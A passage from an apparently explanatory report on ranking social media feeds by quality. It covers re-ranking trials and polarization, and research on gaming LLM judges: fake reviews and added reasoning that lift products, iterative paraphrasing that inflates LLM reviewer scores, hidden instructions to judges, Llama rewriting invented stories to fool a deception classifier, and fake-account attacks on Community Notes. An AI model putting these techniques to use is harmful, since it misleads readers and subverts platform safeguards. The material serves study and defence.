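| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as reported | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

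Polarization fell by about 0.03 standard deviations overall. All five algorithms had estimates in that direction, but only two had a significant effect alone. One demoted hostile posts as well as raising constructive ones, and the other added news. Raising constructive posts without demoting anything had no clear effect. Demotion might matter more, but the difference between the Perspective algorithms with and without it was small enough to be due to chance.

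On the thermometer, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees. This result is less certain than the one for the whole index, because its margin of error just includes zero. Stray and colleagues note that the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the long term, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth. The reduction is also less than 4 per cent of the average gap of 40 degrees.

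They call the result similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but that figure is a rise in warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. The change seems to have come in roughly equal parts from people warming to the other party and cooling towards their own, so warmth towards the other party probably rose by well under 1.5 degrees.

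Much of the effect may also have come from X. Among participants who had not used X in the weeks before the trial, polarization fell by only 0.015 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, though this group was smaller and its estimate less precise.

Trust in other people rose slightly, by 1.7 points out of 100. The researchers found no significant overall change in well-being, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other party's support for violence, or knowledge of the news. The result on news knowledge matters most for anyone who hopes that ranking by quality will leave people better informed. The surveys tested this knowledge by showing five recent headlines, some altered to be false, and asking which events had happened. Even people whose feeds contained extra reliable news did no better than the control group.

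Users reported slightly worse experiences. The surveys asked whether people had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, or seen something that affected them negatively or was "bad for the world". Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that bad news and challenges to one's beliefs can be unpleasant, and that posts from unfamiliar sources may have displaced ones that users valued. An algorithm can evidently reduce hostility between parties while making the feed less pleasant to use.

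### The effect on time spent

In the pooled results, people spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. These averages cover everyone in the sample, including people who hardly used a given platform, so the changes are proportionally larger than they sound. Control and treated users together averaged only about three minutes a day on X, so 19 seconds is a rise of roughly a tenth.

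The pooled figures may not cover all five algorithms. They are within 0.001 minutes of separate figures in the same paper for the two Perspective algorithms alone. A simple average of the five results for X is +0.13 minutes, less than half the reported +0.32, mainly because Diverse Approval reduced time there by half a minute. The claim that better ranking can increase time on X is well supported for only some of these algorithms.

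Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent on X, likes or reposts, but their experiment was too small to rule out a commercially important loss. Participants shown fewer hostile posts averaged 42 minutes a day on X, compared with 47 in the control group, a difference of 10 per cent that could be chance. Facebook, whose own experiment with a stronger demotion had reduced visits, would have wanted a much more precise estimate before changing its feed.

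### Whether people notice

When Piccardi and colleagues asked participants whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74 per cent said they had noticed nothing, and the share was almost the same in the treated and control groups. This makes it less likely that participants reported warmer feelings because they had guessed what the researchers wanted. It also means a platform could slightly change its users' political feelings without most of them noticing.

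People can recognise a re-ranked feed when they know what to look for. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) ranked people's X feeds by the values expressed in posts. They used Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, which divides human values into 19 kinds, some of which conflict, such as personal achievement and caring for others. A large language model labelled the values in each post, and the system combined these labels with weights for how much of each value the user wanted to see.

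In the first of two experiments, 141 people answered a questionnaire about their values, which determined the weights. In the second, 250 people set the weights with on-screen controls and watched their feeds change. The participants then saw the value-ranked feed and X's original, without being told which was which, and had to pick the one that matched their values. They could tell the two apart, though less well when the ranking combined several values.

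Across 188 re-ranked feeds, the average correlation with X's order was only 0.06, so the two orders were almost unrelated. Ranking by what people say they value therefore produces a very different feed from ranking by what they are likely to click.

This is evidence that a language model's labels can be accurate enough for users to see the result they asked for, but it is not evidence that the posts were any better. A genuine appeal for a sick child and a fraudulent one both express caring, so a model that labels expressions of caring should label both. The experiments also did not test whether using such a feed over time changes users' attitudes.

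### Why a rough score was enough

The trials found measurable effects even though their scores were far from exact, since an average effect on readers can persist despite many scoring mistakes. GPT-3.5 Turbo was already an old model in 2024, and nobody had properly checked the rater behind Diverse Approval, which may be one reason for its weak results.

Suppose a person's feed contains 100 hostile posts, and hiding all of them would make the person 3 degrees warmer towards the other party. A model demotes 70 of them, along with 70 harmless posts. If every hostile post matters equally and losing the harmless ones has no effect, the person still becomes 2.1 degrees warmer. That is most of the possible effect, even though half of the demoted posts were harmless.

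The trials measured effects on readers, so their results would not show mistakes of this kind. A tenant whose justified complaint dropped 200 places would not have been asked about it. Each algorithm also ran in at most about 1,450 browsers, so a wrongly demoted author lost very few readers. With the same mistakes across a whole platform, the author could lose most of their audience. As with the noisy quality score discussed earlier, a good average result supports gentle changes to a feed but not decisions about particular authors.

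No trial ranked posts by honesty. The council candidate who reports a rise in burglaries but leaves out the later fall would have done well under most of these algorithms. Her post is calm and specific, so Perspective might have given it extra points for reasoning. Add News favoured outlets with a record of accuracy, but it would not have moved her post. The evidence that re-ranking can reduce hostility doesn't automatically apply to honesty, because models detect honesty much less reliably than hostility and readers might respond differently.

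### From a few thousand browsers to a whole platform

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such an algorithm for everyone. One reason is that their extension didn't change the feeds on participants' phones, which a platform could. Another is that users influence each other. People who feel less hostile tend to like and share posts that are less hostile, which would improve their friends' feeds. People might also write differently if constructive posts reached more readers.

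The first of these reasons is the strongest, since it requires only that more of the same treatment has a larger effect. Even that is uncertain, because demoting 85 posts a day in one of Piccardi and colleagues' experiments had no more effect than adding 11 in the other. Earlier experiments that researchers ran with Meta are another reason for caution. Stray and colleagues report that showing people a chronological feed, fewer reshared posts or fewer posts from like-minded sources had no detectable effect on polarization. Those changes did not target hostile content directly, so the findings don't contradict the newer results, but access to the platform did not guarantee a large effect.

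They also argue that the effects would last, because an algorithm can keep running, while most other ways of reducing polarization are single sessions whose benefits may fade. According to a review they cite, those other methods shift the thermometer by 5.4 degrees on average, several times their own result. Re-ranking could still be worth more overall because it would reach every user every day, while a single session reaches only a few people. The trial's length of three to four months makes a passing novelty effect unlikely, but it did not follow people after their feeds returned to normal.

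Ranking by such scores could change what authors write for better or worse. In both trials, the people writing the posts didn't know they were being scored, and they had no reason to care because only a few hundred or a few thousand browsers were altered. The classifiers were therefore judging posts that nobody had written to score well. If X announced that it would rank by Perspective's bridging attributes, the activist could begin with his daughter's three-year wait for a flat, say that he feels for the families who have moved here, and end by asking what his neighbours would do. He could gain up to a sixth of a point each for personal story, compassion and curiosity, and still demand that the newcomers leave.

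Other authors might respond as Stray and colleagues hope, by explaining their reasons and treating opponents with more respect. Which response is more common depends on whether it is easier to write a better post or to imitate one. A trial cannot measure this if authors don't know it is happening.

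## How do authors game a quality score?

Authors can raise a score by exploiting a weakness in the model that has nothing to do with the written criteria, such as a tendency to rate longer posts higher. They can also give a post the features that the criteria name, as the activist would by adding a question and a kind word for the newcomers' families. A better model would have fewer weaknesses to exploit, but it would still detect the question and the kind word, because the post does contain them.

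### Text that lifts an item in a ranking

Most measurements of this gaming come from shopping and web search, where sellers and site owners already compete for places in rankings made by language models. In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rank about ten product listings or web passages at a time, then added text to one item in each list. Some additions presented reasoning that concluded the item was the best choice, and others imitated a buyer's review. An automated process rewrote each addition up to five times, checking the ranking after every attempt. The share of queries in which the item ranked in the top three rose from 17 to 57 per cent.

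The fake reviews worked better than the reasoning, putting products in the top three in 67 per cent of cases against 47 per cent. One moved a valve hose from tenth place to first. It reads like an ordinary, rather wordy review by a buyer who had tried several brands and found the others disappointing.

Much shorter additions can also work. In *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2025) added 30 tokens of natural-sounding text to product descriptions. By chance, a product's average rank would be 5.5. With the added text, it was between 2.4 and 5.3, depending on the product and which of four small models ranked it. The method needs access to a model's internal calculations, which a platform can withhold, but Xing and colleagues found that the texts often worked on other models too.

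Other attacks hide instructions to the judge in the text or add phrases chosen to confuse it. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test of 15 attacks and 7 defences on 12 models, which found weaknesses in every type of model. A commercial judge run by Alibaba blocked the standard attacks, but when researchers combined two of them, the average score it gave rose from about 1.5 to more than 6.

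### Style that raises a judge's score

An author can also influence a judge without any hidden instructions. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 14 models mark wrong solutions to maths problems from 0 to 5, with and without an added persuasive sentence. The largest rise was 8 per cent, when GPT-3.5 Turbo's average mark on one set of problems went from 3.88 to 4.19 after the added sentence suggested that the judge had approved similar work before. GPT-4o was the most resistant, but its marks still rose by up to 4.2 per cent. In a feed, changes of this size would mainly affect the order of posts whose scores were already close.

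Repeated rewording has a much larger effect. In *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Kaneko (2026) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 review research papers that conferences had not accepted. Another model reworded each paper's abstract over 32 rounds, using the scores from earlier versions to guide the next. Under the review instructions of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, the average score rose from 2.3 to as much as 4.8 out of 6. Three doctoral students judged that the reworded abstracts kept almost all of the original meaning.

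The feedback mattered, because generating the same number of paraphrases without learning from their scores raised the average only to 2.5. An author therefore gains a lot from testing drafts on the judge or a similar model. The rewording also raised scores on models the attacker had not practised on, though by less. In a separate comparison across conferences, papers that started at an average of 2.7 rose to between 4.2 and 4.5 on the model used for practice, and to between 3.2 and 3.8 on the others.

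Padding a post to raise its score can stop working, or even backfire, when the model changes. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that Gemini and Llama models preferred padded answers, Claude slightly preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared two older judges with five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the older judges, rewarded padding, while all five newer judges sometimes rejected the better answer because the researchers had padded it.

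The newer judges were at least as sensitive to emotion as the older ones. Lukassen and colleagues rewrote good answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone and checked whether judges still preferred them to worse ones. They also tested typed decision models, a new and much cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Emotional tone swayed these models more than any other cue in the study. A typical one chose the better answer 99 per cent of the time before the rewriting and 42 per cent after. The test may exaggerate the effect of tone, because the rewriting could also have made the answers less clear, and anger is more out of place in a maths solution than in a political post. Still, it suggests that an author can gain by removing emotion and changing nothing else.

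Authors can also raise their score by sounding confident. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), judges may prefer an answer that uses "definitely" to one that uses "likely", even when the cautious answer is more accurate. In an honesty score, this bias would penalise authors for admitting doubt.

A platform can't assume that an author with an inflated score was trying to cheat. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested models that judge answers to questions about images. Adding an ordinary, plausible explanation shifted the models' judgments about as much as deliberate persuasion did.

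### Rewording a false claim

Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) tested fact-checking systems in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* by having a small language model reword true and false claims using 15 persuasion techniques. In a sample checked by people, the rewording had changed fewer than 1.5 per cent of claims from true to false or the reverse. A randomly chosen technique reduced the accuracy of three classifiers, based on RoBERTa, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, by about 13 percentage points on average. Typos, synonyms and plain paraphrasing reduced accuracy less.

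An attacker who could try every version of a claim and keep the most damaging one did far better. On FEVER, a dataset of short claims about facts in Wikipedia, this cut the RoBERTa classifier's accuracy from 94 to 16 per cent, even though the researchers had given it the correct evidence. This is a worst case, because the attacker would need to see the classifier's output for each version.

The table shows how often false claims that the RoBERTa classifier had originally caught on FEVER passed as true after a single rewording.

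| Technique | Passed without evidence | Passed with the correct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 73% | 38% |
| Repetition | 33% | 25% |
| Slogans | 74% | 7% |
| Appeal to popularity | 30% | 5% |
| Loaded language | 27% | 4% |
| Name-calling | 12% | 2% |

Evidence stops most of these techniques, but vagueness works partly by making a claim harder to check against the evidence. If a claim says "the holiday season" instead of "Thanksgiving", the evidence no longer clearly contradicts it. In a separate test of the search step, vagueness also removed the keywords a system needs to find the right page. The share of relevant pages in the top five results fell by 54 percentage points with keyword search and by 44 with a method that compares meanings.

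Someone who has made up a claim that the town's water failed a lead test could therefore write that the water "has had problems lately". This vague warning will probably alarm fewer people than a specific one. But it also avoids the charged words that detectors of persuasion techniques find most easily, so the same rewrite could help the author get past both kinds of model.

The systems also wrongly rejected true claims that had been reworded to be more persuasive. On FEVER, with the correct evidence and a randomly chosen persuasion technique, the RoBERTa classifier accepted 7 per cent of the false claims it had previously caught, but rejected 39 per cent of the true claims it had previously accepted. Such a system could therefore harm honest campaigners who use persuasive language more than it helps liars.

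### Making a lie sound true

In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and Llama 3.3 could fool a classifier that told true personal stories from invented ones with 78 per cent accuracy. The researchers chose stories that it had classified correctly and confidently. The human participants and Llama 3.3 had up to ten attempts to rewrite each story so that the verdict changed but the meaning didn't, and they saw the classifier's response after each attempt.

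Llama made 91 per cent of the invented stories pass as true, compared with 53 per cent for the humans. It made only 4 per cent of the true stories pass as invented, compared with 52 per cent for the humans, but an author who wants a high honesty score doesn't need to do that.

The overall results can make Llama's attacks look less serious than they are. The chance that the classifier would rate a random true story as more truthful than a random invented one fell from 0.86 to 0.59 after the humans rewrote the stories, but only to 0.77 after Llama did. Llama made almost everything sound more truthful, including the true stories it was supposed to make sound false, so true stories still tended to score higher than invented ones. On a platform, a liar who used Llama would be competing with honest people who had not used it.

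Authors can raise their score without trying to. When the researchers told Llama to paraphrase the stories, without mentioning deception, 35 per cent of the invented ones passed on the first attempt. When they told it to make the stories sound true, 54 per cent did. An honesty score based on wording could therefore partly measure who uses an AI editor. These figures are for personal stories, in which classifiers can detect lies to some extent. On political arguments the classifiers did no better than chance, so rewording could do little to make them less accurate.

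### What the defences cost

Yu and colleagues built a defence that uses a language model to check each item for five persuasion devices: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, false urgency, attacks on competitors, and a story that leads the reader to a verdict. Two simpler checks test for unnatural text and exaggerated relevance. The system moves suspicious items to the bottom of the ranking and records the reason so the seller can appeal.

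The detector caught 90 per cent of the reasoning attacks and 96 per cent of the fake reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of honest texts. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had pushed an item into the top three. Paraphrasing or shortening every item before ranking blocked a similar share. But on a smaller set of queries, these methods pushed at least 4 per cent of honest items out of the top three, compared with 0.6 per cent for the detector.

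This defence would transfer badly to a feed. If nearly all of 500 million daily posts were honest, flagging 1.2 per cent of them would mean about 6 million wrong flags a day. Political posts also usually have to argue, while a product listing can simply inform buyers. The nurse who gives three reasons to save a hospital and urges readers to act before Friday's vote might be flagged for two of the five devices. Even within search, the system did much worse on web passages than on products, catching only half of the reasoning attacks.

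Simpler defences are less effective. Hwang and colleagues found that warning the judge about persuasion only partly removed its effect. Having another model paraphrase the papers before review weakened Kaneko's attack but did not eliminate it. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), filters for odd text, instructions and harmful content each missed many attacks, and combining them did not solve the problem. The wording of the judge's prompt may be the best place to start, since the survey of judge security reports that wording alone can change a model's resistance by up to 40 percentage points.

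### When a measure becomes a target

Even a model that nobody could fool would be subject to Goodhart's law, usually put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example. Children from homes with more books do better at school, so a school could in theory use the number of books to choose pupils. But once parents knew, they could fill an attic with books that nobody reads, and the number of books would no longer predict how well their children do at school.

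Hardt and colleagues model this as a two-move game. First, a "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Then a "Contestant" sees the rule and changes the facts about themselves if acceptance is worth more than the cost of the change. A sensible Jury plans for this response when it chooses the rule.

Suppose a platform wants to promote posts with a true quality of at least 0.5, and every author can add up to 0.2 to a post's score before the effort outweighs the benefit of extra readers. If the platform promotes posts that score at least 0.5, authors can get posts with a quality of 0.3 promoted. If it raises the threshold to 0.7, only posts with a quality of at least 0.5 can reach it, so its decisions are correct. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam from a Brazilian social network, and it outperformed a standard classifier after even small amounts of gaming.

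This solution burdens honest authors. An author whose post has a quality of 0.6 deserved promotion all along, but must now add 0.1 to get it. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls this extra effort the "social burden" of a rule and shows that protecting an institution from gaming can make it harder for deserving people to pass. The burden can also fall more heavily on some groups than on others.

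Raising the threshold restores perfect accuracy here only because every author can raise their score by the same amount. A party's media team can test 50 versions of a post, while the father worried about lead in the water writes one on his phone. When authors differ in how well they can game the score, a high score could come from a good post or from skill at gaming, so no threshold separates the two.

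### Why rewarding a score makes it less informative

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, describe this as a mixing of two kinds of information. In a simple version, a post's score is:

Score = quality + b × gaming ability

The reward for a high score is b. Suppose that quality and gaming ability vary independently across authors, each with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the score and quality is then:

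Correlation = 1 / √(1 + b²)

With no reward, nobody games the score, and its correlation with quality is 1. That correlation falls to 0.71 when b is 1 and to 0.45 when b is 2. Meanwhile, the score's correlation with gaming ability rises, reaching 0.89 when b is 2.

Gaming is worse than random noise of the same size, because an author's gaming ability carries over from post to post. By the same calculation as for a noisy score, posts in the top 1 per cent when b is 2 would average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean in quality, but 2.4 in gaming ability. The platform would mainly promote the same authors every day, those skilled at gaming the score.

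Gaming distorts a score more if people who are better at it write worse posts. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, suggest that this may happen on shopping sites, where sellers who pay for fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. If the correlation between quality and gaming ability is −0.5, a score with b at 2 has no correlation with quality. The distortion is smaller if the correlation is positive because careful writers are also good at meeting criteria.

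The second of these papers asks how much weight a decision-maker should put on a score that people can game. Suppose that a platform wants each post's reach to match its quality, and sets reach equal to a weight, w, times the score. A larger weight makes a high score more valuable, so authors game in proportion to it, and b equals w. After subtracting averages, reach and error are:

Reach = w × (quality + w × gaming ability)

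Average squared error = (1 − w)² + w⁴

The first part of the error comes from responding too little to real differences in quality. The second comes from rewarding gaming and grows very quickly as the weight increases.

| Weight on the score | Correlation between score and quality | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
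| 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

If a platform tested the score before anyone gamed it, the score would match quality perfectly, and the platform would give it a weight of 1. Once authors responded, the result would be no better than ignoring the score. If the platform then studied the new data, it would cut the weight to 0.5. Authors would game less, the score would look more trustworthy, and the platform would raise the weight to 0.8 after its next study. The next two rounds would give about 0.61 and 0.73, and the weight would eventually settle at 0.68, where new data would no longer lead the platform to change it.

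But the best weight is 0.59. A small cut from 0.68 barely worsens the fit, because the platform is already making the best use of the data, and it improves the data by reducing gaming. The gain in this example is modest, with an error about 9 per cent lower, and to get it the platform must keep the weight at 0.59 even though refitting to the latest data would always give 0.74.

The argument for a smaller weight applies only to a feed that combines quality with engagement. If a platform ranked posts by the quality score alone, multiplying every score by 0.59 would leave the order unchanged. In a combined formula, a smaller weight means that a high quality score raises a post's rank less, so authors have less reason to game it. Facebook weakened a demotion to protect its traffic, but gaming is a reason to limit the weight even at a company that doesn't care about traffic.

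The best weight also depends on who else uses the score. Frankel and Kartik show that letting more people see a measure can make it less informative for those who already relied on it. If advertisers began paying authors according to X's quality score, gaming would become more profitable, and X would learn less from the score. Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues (2020) reach a related result in *Learning from Manipulable Signals*, where an investor watches a firm's performance over time. The firm can secretly manipulate the measure, so too much transparency can reduce what the investor learns.

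AI writing tools could raise or lower the correlation between score and quality. They make gaming easier, which lowers it, but they may also make authors more equal in their ability to game the score, which would raise it. If every author could add the same amount to a score, the order of the posts would again reflect their quality, although everyone would have to use the tools to keep their place.

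### Guides and toolkits for X

YouMind's guide to passing X's quality check is dated 16 May 2026, the day after X updated its public code. Some of the advice would improve a post, such as making a clear argument and including more information. Some is meant to avoid a high slop score, such as varying sentence structure and dropping the stock openings common in AI-written text. YouMind also suggests commenting on a screenshot of a controversial post instead of quoting it, so that any penalty on the original won't spread to the new post. This doesn't help readers, and it makes the source harder to find.

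There is little evidence that the advice works. The guide's author used X's published model and sample weights to predict the order of a real feed. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual order was −0.10, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The live system depended on much more than the public code.

A toolkit called *x-algo*, built on the same release, has Anthropic's Claude imitate Grok's judges, score a draft and suggest improvements before the author posts it. Other functions plan campaigns, draft replies and compare predictions with results. Its developer says the toolkit leaves the posting to people and argues that spam and fake engagement no longer work on X.

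In the developer's own test, three imitation judges each sorted sample posts into the right quality levels. The judges were consistent with one another, but the test doesn't show that they matched X's judge, whose instructions are secret. Kaneko's results suggest that an inexact imitation could still be useful. Rewordings that an attacker had practised on one model also raised scores from others, so keeping a judge's identity secret would only partly protect it. An imitation also gives authors unlimited attempts, and repeated rewording was so effective because it used feedback.

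### The long record of search

Web search has faced this problem for longer than any social feed. When early search engines counted keywords, site owners repeated them, sometimes in text that visitors couldn't see. When Google began counting links as votes for a page, people started selling links. Frankel and Kartik use search as one of their main examples, treating a page's relevance as its quality and its owner's skill at search optimisation as the gaming ability. Google's ranking has remained useful despite decades of gaming, which shows that a score can be gamed without becoming worthless. But Google has to keep changing its methods, and site owners still pay for search optimisation, which suggests that they find gaming worthwhile.

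Authors can now also game answer engines, which use a language model to read several pages and write one answer. Yu and colleagues report that Aggarwal and colleagues raised the visibility of web pages in such answers by up to about 40 per cent by adding citations, quotations or statistics. Another group showed that text on one page could make commercial AI search products leave competitors out of their answers.

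Attacking a rival works when one model compares several items in the same prompt, so a feed that scores each post separately should be less vulnerable to this tactic. Adding statistics would work in either system. For example, the activist's count of 312 flats out of 400, which is true, could raise a score.

### When gaming does no harm

Adding statistics to a page can make it more useful as well as more visible. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes gaming from improvement by their effects, regardless of motive. Gaming changes only the classification, while improvement also changes the true quality. Buying books that nobody reads is gaming, while reading more with a child may be improvement, even if the parents do it only to get the child into a school.

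The same edit can improve a post or only raise its score. Suppose a quality score gives points for citing a source. An invented source would make a post worse, but even a real one may not improve it. A father who adds a link to the notice about lead in the tap water helps his readers even if he does it for the points, because a neighbour can follow the link and see that the notice is old. A council candidate who adds a link to the police report for her opponent's first year gains the same points, but her post remains just as misleading and may become more convincing.

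A platform can do well by rewarding features that are easiest to get by improving the post. A specific, checkable claim is a fairly good example, since a false one exposes its author to correction. A statement that the author "understands both sides" is a poor one, because it is easy to write and commits the author to nothing. Most of the bridging attributes fall between these. Insincere respect, for example, may still make a discussion somewhat calmer, because readers respond to the words. But rewarding respect fails to limit demagoguery, which can be polite.

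### Is honesty or calm cheaper to fake?

Both are easy to fake in a single text, but a calm tone may reduce engagement. In the earlier example of three posts about rents, predicted replies contributed 0.40 of the angry post's engagement score of 0.45. If a calmer version halves the chance of a reply, the post loses 0.20 points. With a quality weight of 0.4, its quality score then has to rise by more than 0.5 to make the change worthwhile. With a weight of 0.6, a rise of just over 0.33 is enough, so a heavier weight encourages gaming.

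An author can make a lie sound honest without making it less attractive. In Pfründer and colleagues' experiment, the rewritten stories had to keep their original meaning and roughly their original length. One request to a free language model was often enough for the rewrite. A score for honest-sounding language is therefore probably the easiest to exploit, and it would protect readers least, since the lie would reach them with its meaning intact.

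Checking claims against evidence makes deception harder. Loaded language and name-calling hardly helped false claims get past the classifier once it had the right evidence. Vagueness, the most effective technique, forced authors to give up detail, while repetition worked less often but let them keep it. Checking also misses statements that are true but misleading, like the candidate's.

A score for calm has a different fault. To raise it, the tenant whose neighbours died in the fire would have to give up as many replies as the activist, even though the tenant's anger is justified and the accusation is true.

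## Which designs are harder to game?

If a score depends only on wording, an author can raise it with little effort by changing the words. Other designs rely on evidence that is harder to fake, such as votes from opponents or a record built up over months.

| Basis of the score | What a manipulator has to fake |
|---|---|
| A model's reading of the post | The wording |
| Votes from people who usually disagree | Accounts that appear to belong to opposing sides |
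| The author's track record | Months of good conduct, or the money to buy an account that has it |
| Random human audits | A post that would satisfy a careful reviewer |
| Several independent judges | Wording that fools most of them at once |
| Secret or changing criteria | Wording that fits criteria the author has to guess |
| Criteria chosen by each user | Wording that fits many people's criteria |

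### Approval from people who usually disagree

The best-documented alternative is X's Community Notes. X shows a volunteer's note to everyone only if it earns "Helpful" status from other volunteers' ratings. X assigns that status using bridging, which means favouring content approved by people who usually disagree with one another, so a majority of votes isn't enough.

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, set out the formula at the centre of the system. Several of them work on Community Notes at X. A volunteer rates a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and the algorithm predicts each rating like this:

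Predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + rater viewpoint × note viewpoint

The rater term is high for people who call most notes helpful. The viewpoints are numbers that the algorithm infers from past ratings, so people who rate alike get similar numbers. In practice, these numbers mostly follow the divide between left and right. The algorithm picks the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty on large values. The note term is the support for a note that raters' viewpoints and generosity don't explain, and X uses it to decide whether to show the note.

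Suppose two volunteers write notes on the council candidate's post about burglaries. One note reads, "Typical scaremongering from a party that can't stop lying." The other reads, "Police figures show burglaries rose from four to six that year and have since fallen to two." Fifty people rate each note. The candidate's supporters have a viewpoint of 0.8, and her opponents have a viewpoint of −0.8. The overall mean and rater term add up to 0.34 for everyone.

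| Note | Opponents who find it helpful | Supporters who find it helpful | Note viewpoint | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 45 of 45 | 0 of 5 | −0.625 | 0.16 |
| Police figures | 23 of 25 | 22 of 25 | −0.025 | 0.56 |

Both notes have 45 helpful votes out of 50, but viewpoint can explain the votes on the insult. The algorithm predicts 0.34 + 0.16 + (−0.8 × −0.625) = 1 for opponents and 0.34 + 0.16 + (0.8 × −0.625) = 0 for supporters, which matches the votes exactly. Viewpoint explains almost nothing about the votes on the police figures, so the note term has to be high. These values leave out the penalty, which would lower the 0.56 to roughly 0.47.

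According to Selvam and colleagues, the threshold for the note term is typically 0.40, and a note needs at least four helpful ratings from each side, sometimes more. The June 2025 version of the code also required the note's viewpoint to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The insult fails all three tests. The note with the police figures passes them and also supplies what the candidate left out, which a system that only checked her claim would miss.

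### Accurate notes, but few of them

The notes that X shows are mostly reliable. A paper by X's own team, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), cites a study in which 97 per cent of the examined notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. It also cites evidence that reposts fall by 46 per cent once a post has a note. But the accuracy figure describes only the notes in that study, and vaccines are a favourable subject because good sources exist.

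In classifier terms, Community Notes has high precision but low recall. Most notes never appear. In data from January 2025, 7.9 per cent of 1.85 million notes had Helpful status, 4.0 per cent were rated not helpful and 88.1 per cent still needed more ratings. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, report that published notes took an average of 26 hours to appear, by which time a post has usually reached most of the people who will see it. They cite another study in which 74 per cent of the misleading posts that had accurate notes never displayed one.

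Community Notes seems to miss the largest share of false claims where political feeling is strongest. During the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election, an influencer presented screenshots of the Associated Press's changing vote counts as evidence of fraud. DiResta writes in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that the news agency, the governor and law enforcement all disputed the claim, but that none of the notes proposed by people and AI systems got enough cross-party support. NewsGuard found in October that Community Notes had missed the vast majority of false claims about the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

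This is the price of requiring agreement. A side that believes a false story can block the correction without cheating, simply by voting honestly.

### What it takes to fake agreement

Blocking a note dishonestly is easier than getting a bad one published. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and earned Helpful status within about three hours. The account that had posted the claim then asked its 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. Ordinary raters might have caused the change, since notes often lose their status as more ratings arrive. But researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found at least twenty other such appeals by that channel and a second one.

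Truong and colleagues simulated this kind of attack by running X's public code on invented notes and raters. Even when every rater was honest, the algorithm failed to publish 30 to 40 per cent or more of the helpful notes, depending on how polarised and how lenient the raters were. When a fifth of the raters voted down every helpful note that favoured one side, the algorithm published almost none of that side's helpful notes and treated the other side's notes as before. If raters mostly rated notes from one side, it could be enough for 5 per cent of them to vote this way.

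X's data listed 1.15 million raters, so 5 per cent would be nearly 58,000 accounts. An attacker interested in a single note needs far fewer. Selvam and colleagues show how a small group could get a poor note published in two stages:

1. Each fake account rates existing notes as a person with a chosen viewpoint would. The attacker predicts those ratings with a small model trained on X's public data.
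2. Once the accounts appear to come from different sides, they all rate the target note as helpful, and the algorithm treats this as agreement between opponents.

In a simulation, 100 fake accounts that each rated 100 notes reached positions from −0.4 to 0.4 on the viewpoint scale. The researchers then calculated that 10.7 per cent of recent notes that scored below the median would need fewer than ten extra ratings to pass the threshold, if fake accounts could hold any position from −1 to 1. With the range that the simulated accounts reached, the figure is 7.0 per cent. No note that scored low enough to count as not helpful could pass with fewer than ten extra ratings.

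The researchers estimate that ten ratings from ten accounts would cost $30.50, based on $3 per account for a month's phone plan and five cents of labour per rating. The real cost would probably be higher. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026) reports that volunteers must have been active on X for six months and have a verified phone number and a clean record. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly vote together, so reusing the same ten accounts is risky.

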